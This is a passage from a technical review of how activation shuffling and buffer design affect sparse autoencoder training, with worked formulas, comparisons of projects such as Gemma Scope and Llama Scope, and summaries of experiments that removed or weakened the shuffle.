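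Adam, an optimizer widely used for neural networks, divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Researchers long disagreed on whether it converges without changes to this rule. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) analyses Adam both with replacement and with random shuffling, and notes that shuffling is more common in practice. Both versions assume that each draw or shuffle is made from the whole dataset, so neither describes a buffer that moves along a stream.

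All of these theorems bound the loss, the gradient, or the distance to a minimum or to a set of stationary points. They do not determine which stationary point a run reaches, so two SAEs could satisfy every one of these guarantees and have no features in common. Under strong convexity there is only one minimum, and the order affects only the speed. Yun and colleagues also cover losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Every stationary point of such a loss is a global minimum, but there can be many of them, and the theorem bounds only the loss. For dictionaries, *Online Nonnegative CP-Dictionary Learning for Markovian Data* (Lyu, Strohmeier and Needell, 2020) states that without assumptions about how the data arose, one can expect to reach only stationary points, not the global optimum.

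In another problem with one weight, the order of the data can determine which minimum the weight ends up near. Let the average loss be $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which has two equal minima, at 1 and $-1$. One kind of example has this loss minus $0.3w$, and the other has it plus $0.3w$. The weight starts at $w = 0$, with step size 0.1 and blocks of ten. If the first block is of the first kind, the weight reaches 0.46 in ten steps. The opposite block that follows is too weak to push it back, and the weight stays positive from then on. If the other kind comes first, the weight stays negative. Both runs use the same examples in the same proportions and reach the same average loss. From any starting point between about 0.34 and 1, the weight stays positive in every order, so the order affects the outcome only for some starting points.

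This problem also shows that a poor shuffle can make runs agree more. When runs start at $w = 0$ and draw examples i.i.d., about half end on each side by chance. When the stream is unshuffled and always begins with the same kind of example, every run ends on the same side. If SAE training behaves at all like this, weakening the shuffle could make the learned features more alike across runs that read the same stream, but also more dependent on what came first in that stream.

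## How Gemma Scope and other projects shuffle activations

How much order matters in practice depends first on how well real projects mix their data. A full shuffle takes a lot of storage because activations are far larger than text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a collection of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, gives the size of a token of text as 2 bytes and that of its activation at one place in the model as about 8,000 bytes, a factor of 4,096. Most projects therefore shuffle a small part of the stream at a time. None of the projects in this section compared the features learned under different shuffles, so the effect of mixing on the latents has to be calculated or inferred from their papers' descriptions of the method.

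### A buffer that refills when half empty

Suppose a buffer of the most common design holds $2^{19}$ = 524,288 activations, each text sequence has 128 tokens, and the SAE trains on batches of 4,096 activations.

1. The language model reads 4,096 sequences, and their activations fill the buffer.
2. The trainer shuffles the buffer.
3. The SAE trains on 64 batches, which use up half of the buffer.
4. The language model reads 2,048 new sequences to fill the empty half.
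5. The trainer shuffles the old and new activations together and goes back to step 3.

Early users of this design justified it by saying that a batch should contain as few tokens as possible from any one prompt, and that frequent refilling soon gives a buffer with activations from many prompts. They were passing on advice and did not cite an experiment. He et al. give a similar reason, which is that activations from different positions in one document are highly correlated.

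An activation's companions are the other activations in its batch that come from the same sequence, and their number measures how well the buffer does this job. Without a shuffle, a batch consists of 32 complete sequences, so every activation has 127 companions. In a freshly shuffled buffer, each of those 127 has a 4,095 in 524,287 chance of landing in the same batch, so an activation has 0.99 companions on average.

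Refilling at the halfway mark improves on this. Half of a sequence's activations leave the buffer in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on, so the sequence reaches the SAE over several hundred steps. Let $s$ be the number of activations per sequence, $B$ the batch size, $C$ the size of the buffer and $p$ the share of it that the SAE uses between refills. After a few rounds the average number of companions settles at

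$$m = \frac{(s-1)\,B}{(2-p)\,C}.$$

The factor $2-p$ arises because an activation leaves after $j$ earlier rounds with probability $p(1-p)^j$, and by then only a share $(1-p)^j$ of its companions remain. The sum of $p(1-p)^{2j}$ over all $j$ is $1/(2-p)$. If the SAE empties the buffer completely, $p = 1$ and an activation has an average of 0.99 companions. With $p = 1/2$, the average falls to 0.66. Very frequent refilling can at best halve the original 0.99, and reducing it further requires a larger buffer or fewer activations per sequence.

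### Gemma Scope: a million activations at a time

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes), which let them train many SAEs on the same files, for instance with different sparsity penalties. By their calculation, keeping the files for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model once more.

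Gemma Scope shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in the model took up about 100 tebibytes, or about 14 kilobytes each. They were stored in files of 10 to 20 gibibytes, so each file must have held roughly 0.8 to 1.6 million activations, about as many as a bucket. An SAE with 16,384 latents trained on 4 billion activations, or about 4,000 buckets, and each bucket supplied about 244 batches.

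Training a single SAE on the 9B model required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so several training jobs shared a group of servers. Each server handled one contiguous slice of the data. It kept a fixed number of batches in memory, handed them out on request and continually replaced the oldest with new ones. Some jobs ran more slowly than others because their SAEs were wider or because they had crashed and restarted. When a job fell behind, a server could go through its slice again to supply the missing batches. This caused the differences in data and order mentioned earlier, which Lieberum and colleagues considered well worth accepting for the gain in efficiency.

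The finished Gemma Scope SAEs provide limited evidence about the effects of data order, because two SAEs for the same place in the model typically differ in sparsity or width as well as in the data they saw. Any of these could cause a difference between their dictionaries.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle "would not significantly improve results, but this was not ...", and say they would welcome further work on the topic. The formula above gives their guess some support. If the texts were 1,024 tokens long, like the sequences on which they evaluated the SAEs, a bucket held activations from about 1,000 texts, and an activation shared its batch with an average of 4.2 others from the same text. The earlier formula for the noise of a batch average applies here with $m$ in place of $s-1$. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.1, a batch of 4,096 was as informative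 as about 2,900 independent activations, compared with about 40 for the unshuffled batch considered earlier. A perfect shuffle would have raised the 2,900 to nearly 4,096, the same gain as making the batch about 40% larger.

But "results" in that sentence probably means the scores that Lieberum and colleagues reported for their SAEs, such as sparsity and reconstruction error. Even if the guess is right about those scores, a perfect shuffle might have produced different features.

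For *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor collection, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for all sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They kept the first collection's shuffling method, batch size and optimizer settings, and they report no test of the shuffle. For some layers, they also released SAEs trained with different random seeds at one combination of width and sparsity. Matching features across these SAEs would measure only the variation under this one shuffle.

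### Buffers that never touch the disk

He and colleagues generated activations during training instead of storing them. Their language model filled a buffer and refilled it whenever the SAE had used half. They estimate that storing the activations would have taken about 2 terabytes of disk and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes per second, while their method can train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor (GPU). However, the language model must generate the activations again for every new SAE at the same place in the model, unless several train at once.

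With several GPUs, each one had its own copy of the language model and its own buffer, and every training batch combined a small draw from each buffer. If the GPUs read different texts, this mixes activations as well as a single buffer with the same total size, because activations from one text can only appear in one GPU's share of the batch. With eight buffers, an activation would therefore share its batch with an eighth as many other activations from its own text as it would if a single buffer the size of one of the eight supplied the whole batch.

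In late 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for *Cross-Layer TopK*. This relative of the SAE reads the inputs of a model's feed-forward blocks and reconstructs their outputs, for all layers at once. Each buffer entry contains 72 vectors, two for each of 36 layers, and the buffer holds only 163,840 entries. To compensate, they keep only 512 random tokens from each sequence. Each draw takes 8,192 entries, and the language model refills the buffer before the next draw. Each optimizer step sums the gradients from four draws, so it uses 32,768 tokens.

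Discarding tokens wastes some of the language model's computation but makes the training data more varied. If the trainer keeps 512 tokens from each 2,048-token sequence, the same number of training examples comes from four times as many texts, and each activation shares the buffer with about a quarter as many others from its own text.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs for four epochs on collections of human and AI writing. They mixed tokens from different documents to avoid unstable training. The main text describes saving all activations beforehand and shuffling uniformly over every token in the dataset. The more detailed appendix instead describes a buffer of 1,000,000 tokens, chosen because saving all activations would have taken too much disk space. They judge the resulting shuffle "reasonably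 uniform" but report no measurement of it.

Their procedure may introduce order that the buffer doesn't remove. Before running the language model, they sample a pool of documents and sort them into bins by length, presumably so that documents processed together need little padding. If the pool is much larger than the buffer, one buffer may contain mostly short documents and the next mostly long ones. Length often correlates with genre, and a token's position in the text affects its activation, so successive batches could differ systematically even though each buffer is perfectly shuffled.

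The table applies the formula to these designs. Its last column converts the companions into an equivalent number of independent activations, again using a correlation of 0.1.

| Design | Activations in the pool | Taken from each text | Used per step | Companions, shuffled | Companions, unshuffled | Equivalent independent activations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, emptied before refilling | 524,288 | 128 | 4,096 | 1.0 | 127 | 3,700 |
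| Example, refilled at half | 524,288 | 128 | 4,096 | 0.66 | 127 | 3,800 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | about 1,000,000 | 1,024 (assumed) | 4,096 | 4.2 | 1,023 | 2,900 |
| Dugan and colleagues | 1,000,000 | up to 1,024 | 4,096 | up to 4.2 | up to 1,023 | at least 2,900 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 163,840 | 512 | 32,768 | 49 | 511 | 5,500 |

Zhuo and colleagues' buffer mixes activations the least, because it is only five times as large as one training step. Each activation shares its draw with 13 other activations from the same text, and the other three draws in the step contain another 36. With a perfect shuffle, the step would be equivalent to six times as many independent activations. Even so, all of these buffers remove most of the clustering within a batch, and a larger batch would also reduce the remaining noise.

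### What a local shuffle cannot do

Shuffling a bucket or buffer mixes only the activations in it. For example, a feature for a rare language might occur in one of every 10,000 documents and be active on all 1,024 tokens of each. A bucket of a million activations holds activations from about 977 documents, so only about one bucket in ten contains the feature at all. The documents with the feature are 2,500 batches apart on average.

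| Shuffle | When the feature appears |
|---|---|
| None | In one or two batches, then not for about 2,500 |
| Buckets of a million | About 4 times per batch for 244 batches, then not for about 2,250 |
| Full | In about a third of all batches, throughout training |

In all three cases, the feature is active about 400,000 times in 4 billion activations, and the shuffle changes only the timing. If the feature is active on a single token in each of those documents, even the timing hardly changes, because its occurrences are already far apart. A local shuffle is therefore inadequate mainly for features that are rare across documents but frequent within them. Bricken and colleagues suspected that rare features are harder for an SAE to find because they appear less often in the data, and used a large training set partly for that reason. Poor mixing would add to that difficulty.

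The calculation assumes that the documents arrive in random order. In a sorted corpus, even common features are frequent in some stretches of the data and rare in others. A project can easily avoid this by shuffling the documents completely before the language model reads them, since at 2 bytes per token the text behind 4 billion activations takes up only about 8 gigabytes. The buffer then only has to separate tokens from the same document. He and colleagues sampled their text from SlimPajama, a public corpus of web pages, code, books and papers, and preserved the proportion of each source in the whole sample, but keeping those proportions in each buffer also requires a random order.

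Some projects order their training data on purpose. McDougall and colleagues initialized the SAEs for their chat models from the finished SAEs for the base models, then trained them on conversations. All of these SAEs therefore trained on general text before chat, and shuffling within either stage doesn't change that order.

### How poor mixing could change the latents

Several training rules depend on the SAE's recent inputs or on the rest of the batch, so poor shuffling could affect the learned features through each of them. The effects described below are inferences from those rules, and no source in this section tests them by varying the shuffle.

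#### Rules for dead latents

In the rare-language example, with buckets of a million, a latent could count as dead merely because its subject is absent. This would happen about a third of the time with the 10-million-token limit of Gao and colleagues, and about nine times in ten with the limit of 20 batches of 8,192 that Gerasimov and colleagues use. After a full shuffle, the expected number of occurrences is about 1,000 within the longer limit and 16 within the shorter one, so a working latent would practically never count as dead.

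Zhuo and colleagues' limit is 250 steps, or 8.2 million tokens. They take only 512 tokens from each sequence, so those tokens come from 16,000 sequences, and the chance that none of them contains the feature is 20%. If they had kept every token from 2,048-token sequences, the chance would have been 67%. Sampling tokens therefore protects rare latents as well as reducing noise.

The consequences depend on the remedy for dead latents. Zhuo and colleagues use a version of Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32, so a latent might survive a long absence with little change. Bricken and colleagues reset the encoder weights, which is more drastic. If the activations for the reset come from the current buffer, the new latents will also start out specialized in the texts in that buffer. Dugan and colleagues use neither remedy, and He and colleagues apply no auxiliary loss because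 dead latents were rarely an issue in their SAEs, so neither project's latents can be changed in this way.

#### Selection and penalties across a batch

Under BatchTopK, latents compete within a batch to be active, and only the active ones receive a gradient. Zhuo and colleagues tested a version of it for their transcoder and state that the method relies on large, randomly mixed batches. It left 26.98% of the variance unexplained in training and 29.04% on new data, where a fixed threshold for each latent replaced the competition. The average number of active latents fell from 360 in training to 289 on the new data.

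They trace the loss to how the method sets the thresholds. For each latent, it averages the smallest activation that survived selection in each batch, skipping batches in which the latent was never active. A latent's activations tend to come in bursts, so the average uses only the batches in which the latent was most active, and the threshold comes out too high, especially for rare latents. This is the closest any of these projects comes to observing an effect of clustering, but the result concerns thresholds set after training and comes from a transcoder rather than an SAE, and the mixing was the same throughout.

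It's unclear whether a worse shuffle would raise or lower these thresholds. With more clustering, the latent would appear in fewer batches but be active more often in each of them. This would tend to lower the thresholds, because the smallest of many activations is usually lower than the smallest of a few. Stronger competition within those batches would tend to raise them.

McDougall and colleagues also penalize latents that are active too often, as measured on the current batch. The penalty was strong enough to eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Suppose 3% of documents are source code and one latent is active on every token of code. In about one in nine unshuffled batches of four documents, this latent would appear to be active on at least a quarter of all tokens, and the penalty could weaken it even though its true frequency is only 3%. In a shuffled bucket of 977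 random documents, the share of code would usually be between 2% and 4%. A local shuffle therefore prevents this problem, provided the documents come in random order.

#### Adam's running averages

In both Gemma Scope collections, the average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator has a decay factor of 0.999, so it reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps, or four buckets. The decay factor for the gradients themselves is 0, so the numerator is just the current gradient. He et al. set the gradient decay factor to 0.9, which averages over about ten steps.

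Adam's division reduces the influence of clustered examples. If a document's 1,024 activations all fall into one batch, they produce a single large gradient, but that gradient also increases the denominator, which largely offsets its size. If the same activations are spread over many batches, they produce many small gradients, and Adam scales up each one.

The effect could be large for the rare language. Suppose its latent receives gradients only from these documents, one document arrives every 2,500 steps, every activation contributes the same gradient to a given weight, and the small constant in Adam's denominator is negligible. With Gemma Scope's settings, one document then moves the weight by about 30 times the learning rate without a shuffle, about 670 times with buckets of a million activations, and about 1,350 times with a full shuffle. Bucket shuffling would therefore give about half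 the movement of a full shuffle.

These assumptions exaggerate the difference. In real training, the pull weakens as the latent improves, and a latent that also responds to common text constantly receives gradients, which keeps its denominator steady. The calculation still suggests that poor mixing would do the most harm to new latents for rare, concentrated subjects, since they still have far to move. It might also explain how a shuffle could affect those latents while barely changing the average reconstruction error.

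#### Schedules

Many projects change the learning rate during training. He and colleagues reduce it linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps and report that this helps considerably. Zhuo and colleagues reduce it from almost the beginning, to a tenth of its peak value. Lowering the learning rate should partly protect against poor mixing. In the example with two quadratics, shrinking the steps removed the displacement caused by the most recent block, and it may similarly keep an SAE from ending up biased towards its last few buckets.

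The same schedule also makes a text's position in the stream matter more. With Zhuo and colleagues' schedule, the first half of the data receives about 70% of the total learning rate. This makes little difference to a feature found in hundreds of documents spread over the run. But a feature found in one document in a million would appear in only about four documents among 4 billion activations, and with a local shuffle, its chance of being learned would depend on whether those four came early or late. A full shuffle would scatter their tokens over the whole run.

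The beginning of training also differs from the rest because many projects introduce sparsity gradually. He and colleagues reduce the number of active latents per token from 4,096 to its final value (50 in their test of this method) over the first tenth of training. Without this gradual reduction, the latents did not begin to activate until about a third of the way through training, although the final reconstruction error was the same. Lieberum and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty from zero over 10,000 steps, and McDougall and colleagues over 50,000. If latents first specialize during this phase, the texts in it could have a lasting influence.

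Ten thousand steps of 4,096 activations each cover about 40,000 documents of 1,024 tokens. If the documents are in random order, they include a fair sample of every common subject but only about four documents with the rare language. If the corpus is sorted by source, they might all come from one source, and the latents would begin to specialize before the SAE had seen any others.

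## Experiments that removed or weakened the shuffle

In the most direct test of whether SAEs need shuffled activations, Arthur Conmy (2023) removed the shuffle when training SAEs on a one-layer language model and saw no harm, as described in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Later evidence is mixed. A team that included Conmy reported the opposite for a larger model, a fine-tuning study found that more varied batches made little difference, and a study of DNA models found that poor mixing lowered scores and changed which model ranked best.

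### Conmy's runs without a shuffle

Conmy tested which parts of the SAE training recipe matter most, using the feed-forward layer of a small transformer built by Neel Nanda. The normal runs drew batches of 4,096 activations from a shuffled buffer of $2^{19}$, the same size as in the earlier worked example. Three SAEs trained without the shuffle were all on the Pareto frontier of L0 and loss recovered, meaning that no other SAE in the comparison had both fewer active latents and a higher loss recovered. Conmy had expected training to get much worse without the shuffle, but these SAEs even looked better than the shuffled runs that used the best known choices for everything else. Conmy ranked shuffling last of five ingredients, behind dictionary width, resetting dead latents, learning-rate warm-up and the learning rate.

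The text sequences had 128 tokens, so an unshuffled batch held 32 whole sequences. With the illustrative correlation of 0.1 used earlier, such a batch is as informative as about 300 independent activations, compared with about 3,800 for a batch from the shuffled buffer. Removing the shuffle had no visible effect on the two scores, even though at this correlation it cut the information in each batch by a factor of about twelve.

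According to Conmy, however, the data loader still delivered the documents in random order, although a good deal of correlation remained. The experiment removed only the mixing of tokens from different documents, so it doesn't show what would happen with a sorted corpus.

The runs were also short. Most in the post lasted about 60,000 steps, or 245 million activations, and the unshuffled ones stopped earlier. Conmy argues that this strengthens the result, since the unshuffled SAEs did well with less training. That is reasonable if scores only improve with time, but resetting dead latents complicates the comparison. Conmy reset them at 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, and each reset raised loss recovered and temporarily raised L0. Two runs that stop a different number of steps after their last reset are therefore at different stages of training. *Improving Dictionary Learning with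 Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which Conmy co-wrote, mentions the same difficulty with resets and reports that loss curves did not flatten until just over a billion activations.

These results make it unlikely that the shuffle was vital to these two scores on this model. They can't show that removing it helps, because there were only three runs and Conmy considered the test set of 100 too small. Conmy did not recommend dropping the shuffle. In an early result on another model, the effect again seemed small, and its direction was unclear.

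*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports the contrary finding in a footnote, that shuffling the buffer of a million activations was important for the open model Pythia-2.8B. It gives no figures and doesn't name the score that was affected, so the size of the effect is unknown. But it points to a likely reason for the disagreement, which is that the sequences had 2,048 tokens. With the same batch size of 4,096, an unshuffled batch contained only two sequences, equivalent to about 20 independent activations at a correlation of 0.1.

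The model's depth may matter too. A one-layer transformer has only one round of attention to pass information between tokens, so activations from the same text should have less in common than in a deep model. Conmy also expected many latents in the sparsest SAEs to represent single tokens, and shuffling matters least for those.

### A different result or wasted compute

In 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of project ideas. In one entry, the team wrote that no one had publicly analysed how much shuffling matters for SAEs, and asked whether a larger batch and a higher learning rate could make up for not shuffling.

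Leo Gao, who had led the work on SAEs for GPT-4, replied that shuffling mainly affects efficiency. Gao was confident that, with a well-tuned learning rate and batch size, training without a shuffle eventually converges to the same thing as training with one. It takes more compute, probably a lot more. Gao based this guess on preliminary experiments and intuition.

A commenter pointed out that Gao and colleagues had used batches of 131,072 activations and sequences of 64 tokens, so even an unshuffled batch of that size would contain 2,048 different sequences. The commenter would have been very surprised if such a batch were much less efficient than 131,072 activations drawn at random, and thought that even 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens might do about as well. Gao disagreed about the 64-token sequences with 80% confidence, assuming that both versions got their best settings.

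Gao's argument was that a correlated batch acts like a smaller batch of independent activations. If a batch contained 64 copies of every activation, it would carry no more information than a batch one 64th of the size, but the SAE would still have to process every copy. The earlier formula for the noise of a batch average makes this precise. With $s$ tokens from each sequence and a correlation of $\rho$ between their gradients, the effective batch size, meaning the equivalent number of independent activations, is

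$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (s-1)\rho}.$$

For the batches of 64-token contexts that Gao and the commenter discussed, the effective batch size is about 18,000 tokens if $\rho = 0.1$ and 2,048 if $\rho = 1$, the case of exact copies. The table also lists the effective size of the other unshuffled batches discussed so far.

| Unshuffled batch | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
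| 2,048 sequences of 64 tokens | 80,000 | 18,000 | 2,048 |
| 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 6,100 | 640 | 64 |
| 32 sequences of 128 tokens (one-layer model) | 1,800 | 300 | 32 |
| 2 sequences of 2,048 tokens (Pythia-2.8B) | 190 | 20 | 2 |

A smaller effective batch is a problem only if the full batch was no larger than necessary. Gao argued that the full batch was not too large, because with tuned settings a batch of 131,072 makes about as much progress per activation as a batch of 4,096. If so, every independent activation in the large batch contributes to training, and unshuffled training on 64-token sequences would need about 7.3 times as many activations at $\rho = 0.1$, or 1.6 times as many at $\rho = 0.01$. The increase would be smaller if larger batches bring diminishing returns.

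The published evidence does not clearly support Gao's argument. The paper by Gao and colleagues states that batch size substantially affects the loss an SAE reaches with a given amount of compute, and that only the loss at convergence was nearly independent of batch size. If larger batches were less efficient, part of the 131,072-token batch was surplus, and correlation between tokens could reduce the effective batch size by that amount with little harm.

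The other unknown is $\rho$. The commenter came to think that tokens in the same text might share more information than first assumed, and that the share probably grows with model size. A model that predicts the next word from the current one alone ignores the context, whereas a capable model retains much of it. Skipping the shuffle would then do more harm in larger models, which fits the difference between Conmy's one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B.

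Lubana and colleagues' figure of up to 80% can't be used as a value for $\rho$, because it measures how well 500 activations together account for another activation, while $\rho$ describes pairs of gradients.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) splits the correlation between activations in a sequence into two parts. One spans the whole sequence and depends only on how often each latent is active in it, while the other depends on token order. Randomly permuting the tokens within each sequence keeps the first part and destroys the second. Only the first part matters for an unshuffled batch of whole sequences, because reordering tokens inside a batch doesn't change the batch average. Shuffling tokens within their own sequence would therefore have no effect on an SAE trained on such batches, so the shuffle has to mix tokens from different texts.

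Since the sequence-wide part depends on the latents, $\rho$ surely differs between them. A latent for a particular surname may be active once in a text, while a latent for French may be active on every token. In the unshuffled batch with 64-token sequences, the first would have an effective batch size close to 131,072 and the second close to 2,048. If this inference from the formula is right, not shuffling would waste compute mainly on features that last for a whole text. With a limited training budget, an SAE might learn those features late or not at all.

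In Gao's claim, "the same thing" could mean the same loss or the same latents. If the documents arrive in random order, an unshuffled batch is still a fair sample of sequences, and its gradient is correct on average. Shuffled and unshuffled training therefore minimize the same expected loss, at least when the loss for one activation does not depend on the rest of the batch. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for the small version of GPT-2 converged to the same loss at different batch sizes when the other settings were right. This makes it plausible that unshuffled training also ends at the same loss. It is much weaker evidence that unshuffled training ends with the same latents, because very different dictionaries can have equal losses.

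### Karvonen's test of batch size

SAEs trained end to end cannot use shuffled activations. Ordinary SAE training only compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$, so the trainer can mix activations freely. End-to-end training instead puts $\hat{x}$ into the language model, runs the rest of the model, and penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original predictions. The model needs all the tokens of a sequence together for this. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained on 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. At $\rho = 0.1$, that is an effective batch of about 160. Apollo Research suggested that a larger batch could replace the shuffle, but at the same $\rho$, matching 4,096 independent activations would take about 410 sequences per step.

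*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) proposed a method that needs less compute. The SAE first trains in the ordinary way on shuffled activations, and the loss also includes the KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE in place.

Because this last stage can't use shuffled activations, Karvonen checked whether the correlation within batches did any harm. The test compared 2 and 32 sequences per step, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and sequences of 1,024 tokens. SAEBench scores showed only slight differences, and Karvonen judged them insignificant.

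These scores are more informative about individual latents than loss recovered is. Sparse probing, one of the SAEBench tests, checks whether a single latent tracks a known concept, such as the topic of a text. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents associated with a concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse. If the smaller batches had badly damaged the latents, some of these scores would probably have fallen.

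The effective batch size was 16 times larger with 32 sequences than with 2, whatever the value of $\rho$. Both runs used 25 million tokens, so the run with larger batches took only about 760 steps, compared with 12,200 for the other. Unless the learning rate is adjusted, having fewer steps can offset the benefit of less noisy gradients, so similar scores don't prove that correlation is harmless.

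The test had no shuffled run. At $\rho = 0.1$, even the batch of 32 sequences was equivalent to only about 320 independent activations, compared with 32,768 for a perfectly shuffled batch with the same number of tokens. The SAEs had already finished ordinary training on shuffled activations and their latents had specialized. Fine-tuning also normally used a low learning rate that fell to zero. The result is good evidence that a finished SAE can tolerate a short period of unshuffled training with few texts per step, but it is only weak evidence about SAEs trained that way from the start.

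Karvonen measured how far fine-tuning moved each SAE's weights, using the cosine similarity between the weights before and after. The decoder vectors moved more than the encoder vectors in most of the SAEs. Karvonen did not report a similar comparison of the two batch sizes, which would have shown whether the extra variety changed the dictionary.

Karvonen suspected that the missing shuffle affected two other results. In the first, the L0 of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty drifted during fine-tuning, although Karvonen had scaled the new loss so that the old penalty should have given the same L0. A small controller kept L0 on target by raising or lowering the penalty by 0.1% at each step. The drift may have come from the unshuffled activations or from the new loss, whose gradients point in different directions from the old loss's even if the two losses are the same size.

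SAEs trained end to end for all 500 million tokens had about the same cross-entropy as SAEs trained with the two-stage method, but notably lower scores on several SAEBench tests. Karvonen guessed that correlated batches had lowered the scores and that much larger batches might help. However, all the SAEs in this comparison, including those trained only to reconstruct activations, saw the same data in the same order, one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so correlated batches can't explain the gap by themselves. They could still contribute if they do more harm under the end-to-end loss, and the sweep over batch sizes that Karvonen recommends would help test this.

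Karvonen also cites Lieberum and colleagues for the claim that shuffling improves performance, though they guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would add little.

Braun and colleagues also used these settings, including the batches of 16 whole sequences, to train ordinary SAEs on GPT-2. Two of these SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, judging by maximum-cosine matching. The seed determined both the initialization and the training texts, so SAEs can agree considerably without a shuffle, even when they start from different weights and see different data. The study had no shuffled pair for comparison, and shuffling might have made the SAEs agree more.

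SAEs trained only on the KL divergence learned quite different features with different seeds. When the loss also included the reconstruction error in later layers, the features were similar across seeds. All of these SAEs trained without a shuffle, so the loss function determined whether their features agreed.

### Buffers and data loaders in a DNA benchmark

The most detailed measurements of a weak shuffle come from genetics. *Same Model, Better Performance* (Greco and Rawlik, 2025) examines BEND, a benchmark for language models trained on DNA. For most of its tasks, BEND runs a DNA model over many stretches of the genome, saves the output vectors to disk, and trains a small network to predict a biological label from them. This data pipeline closely resembles that of an SAE trained on stored activations. But the small network, unlike an SAE, learns from labels, so its results apply to SAEs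 only by analogy.

BEND stored most of its data in genome order, where neighbouring samples are often similar and may overlap. It split the vectors into files called shards. Each worker (a data-loading process) read one shard at a time from start to finish and passed its contents through a small buffer, from which it drew random batches. A single worker read the shards one after another. With several workers, successive batches came from different shards, but each batch still came from a single shard.

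For predicting CpG methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, the default was one worker and a buffer of 200 of the 959,039 training samples. For gene finding, the buffer held 1,000 of 4,783 samples. Greco and Rawlik varied the number of workers or the buffer size, and repeated each test after fully shuffling the samples before storage. The table gives their results for HyenaDNA, a small model. The first two tasks use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions. Gene finding uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random guesses.

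| Task | What varied | Genome order, less mixing | Genome order, more mixing | Fully shuffled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CpG methylation (AUROC) | 1 or 15 workers | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.900 and 0.901 |
| Histone modification (AUROC) | 1 or 9 workers | 0.756 | 0.766 | 0.771 and 0.772 |
| Gene finding (MCC) | no buffer or 1,000 samples | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.108 and 0.112 |

The number of workers and the buffer size mattered when the data was in genome order, but hardly mattered after a full shuffle. Greco and Rawlik describe the loss from removing the gene-finding buffer as about 4%, by which they mean 0.04 on the MCC scale, or about a third of the score of 0.115.

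The methylation results also help to separate two kinds of poor mixing, similarity between successive batches and uniformity within each batch. Adding workers reduces the first but not the second. For methylation, this produced less than a third of the improvement that a full shuffle did, so most of the full shuffle's benefit must have come from more variety within each batch or from removing whatever slow drift remained. For histone modification (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA), the extra workers produced more than half of the full shuffle's improvement.

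Greco and Rawlik suggest that overlap between neighbouring samples explains why methylation gained so much. In that task, 37% of consecutive samples overlapped, typically by 90% of their length. For histone modification, 17% overlapped, typically by 20%. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because only 3% of consecutive samples overlapped in the gene-finding task, where results were much worse without the buffer. Neighbouring stretches of the genome can also resemble each other without overlapping.

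Poor mixing didn't affect all models equally. In the methylation task with default settings, a full shuffle raised HyenaDNA's score from 0.868 to 0.900, DNABERT-2's from 0.893 to 0.910, and ResNet-LM's from 0.890 to 0.919. DNABERT-2 went from marginally ahead of ResNet-LM to clearly behind it, so anyone choosing a model from the original scores would have picked the wrong one for this task.

A similar problem could arise in comparisons of SAEs. As Greco and Rawlik note, a buffer with a fixed amount of memory holds fewer samples when each vector is larger. If researchers used the same buffer memory for two language models, one with 768 coordinates per activation and one with 4,096, the larger model's buffer would hold about a fifth as many activations. Each activation would then share its batch with about five times as many others from its own text. A difference between the two sets of SAEs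 might therefore partly reflect the shuffle.

The size of the effects in BEND is less likely to carry over to SAEs. Labels in genome order can come in long runs of the same label, which pull a classifier in one direction, much as the blocks of identical examples did in the earlier calculation. BEND's small networks also train on the data repeatedly, whereas most SAEs train on each activation once. The closest parallel would be an SAE trained on a sorted corpus with a small buffer.

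### Scores and latents

All three experiments measured performance. Conmy used L0 and loss recovered, Karvonen used SAEBench scores, and Greco and Rawlik used prediction scores. None of the experiments matched the latents or internal units of a well-mixed run with those of a poorly mixed one. Conmy acknowledged that interpretability and usefulness matter more than L0 and loss recovered, but used these two metrics because they are much easier to compute.

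Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs matched the two-stage SAEs in cross-entropy, but the two kinds had such different SAEBench scores that Karvonen thought they might have found fundamentally different features. Deleting the shuffle could have changed the features of Conmy's SAEs just as much without moving them off the frontier.

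## Seed studies that kept the batch order fixed

Several teams have trained the same SAE more than once and matched latents across the trained copies, which the experiments on removing or weakening the shuffle did not do. In the seed studies described here, all runs saw the same batches in the same order and only the initialization differed, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about order. They measure how many latents, and what kinds, depend on the arbitrary choice of starting weights.

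### Nine runs on identical batches

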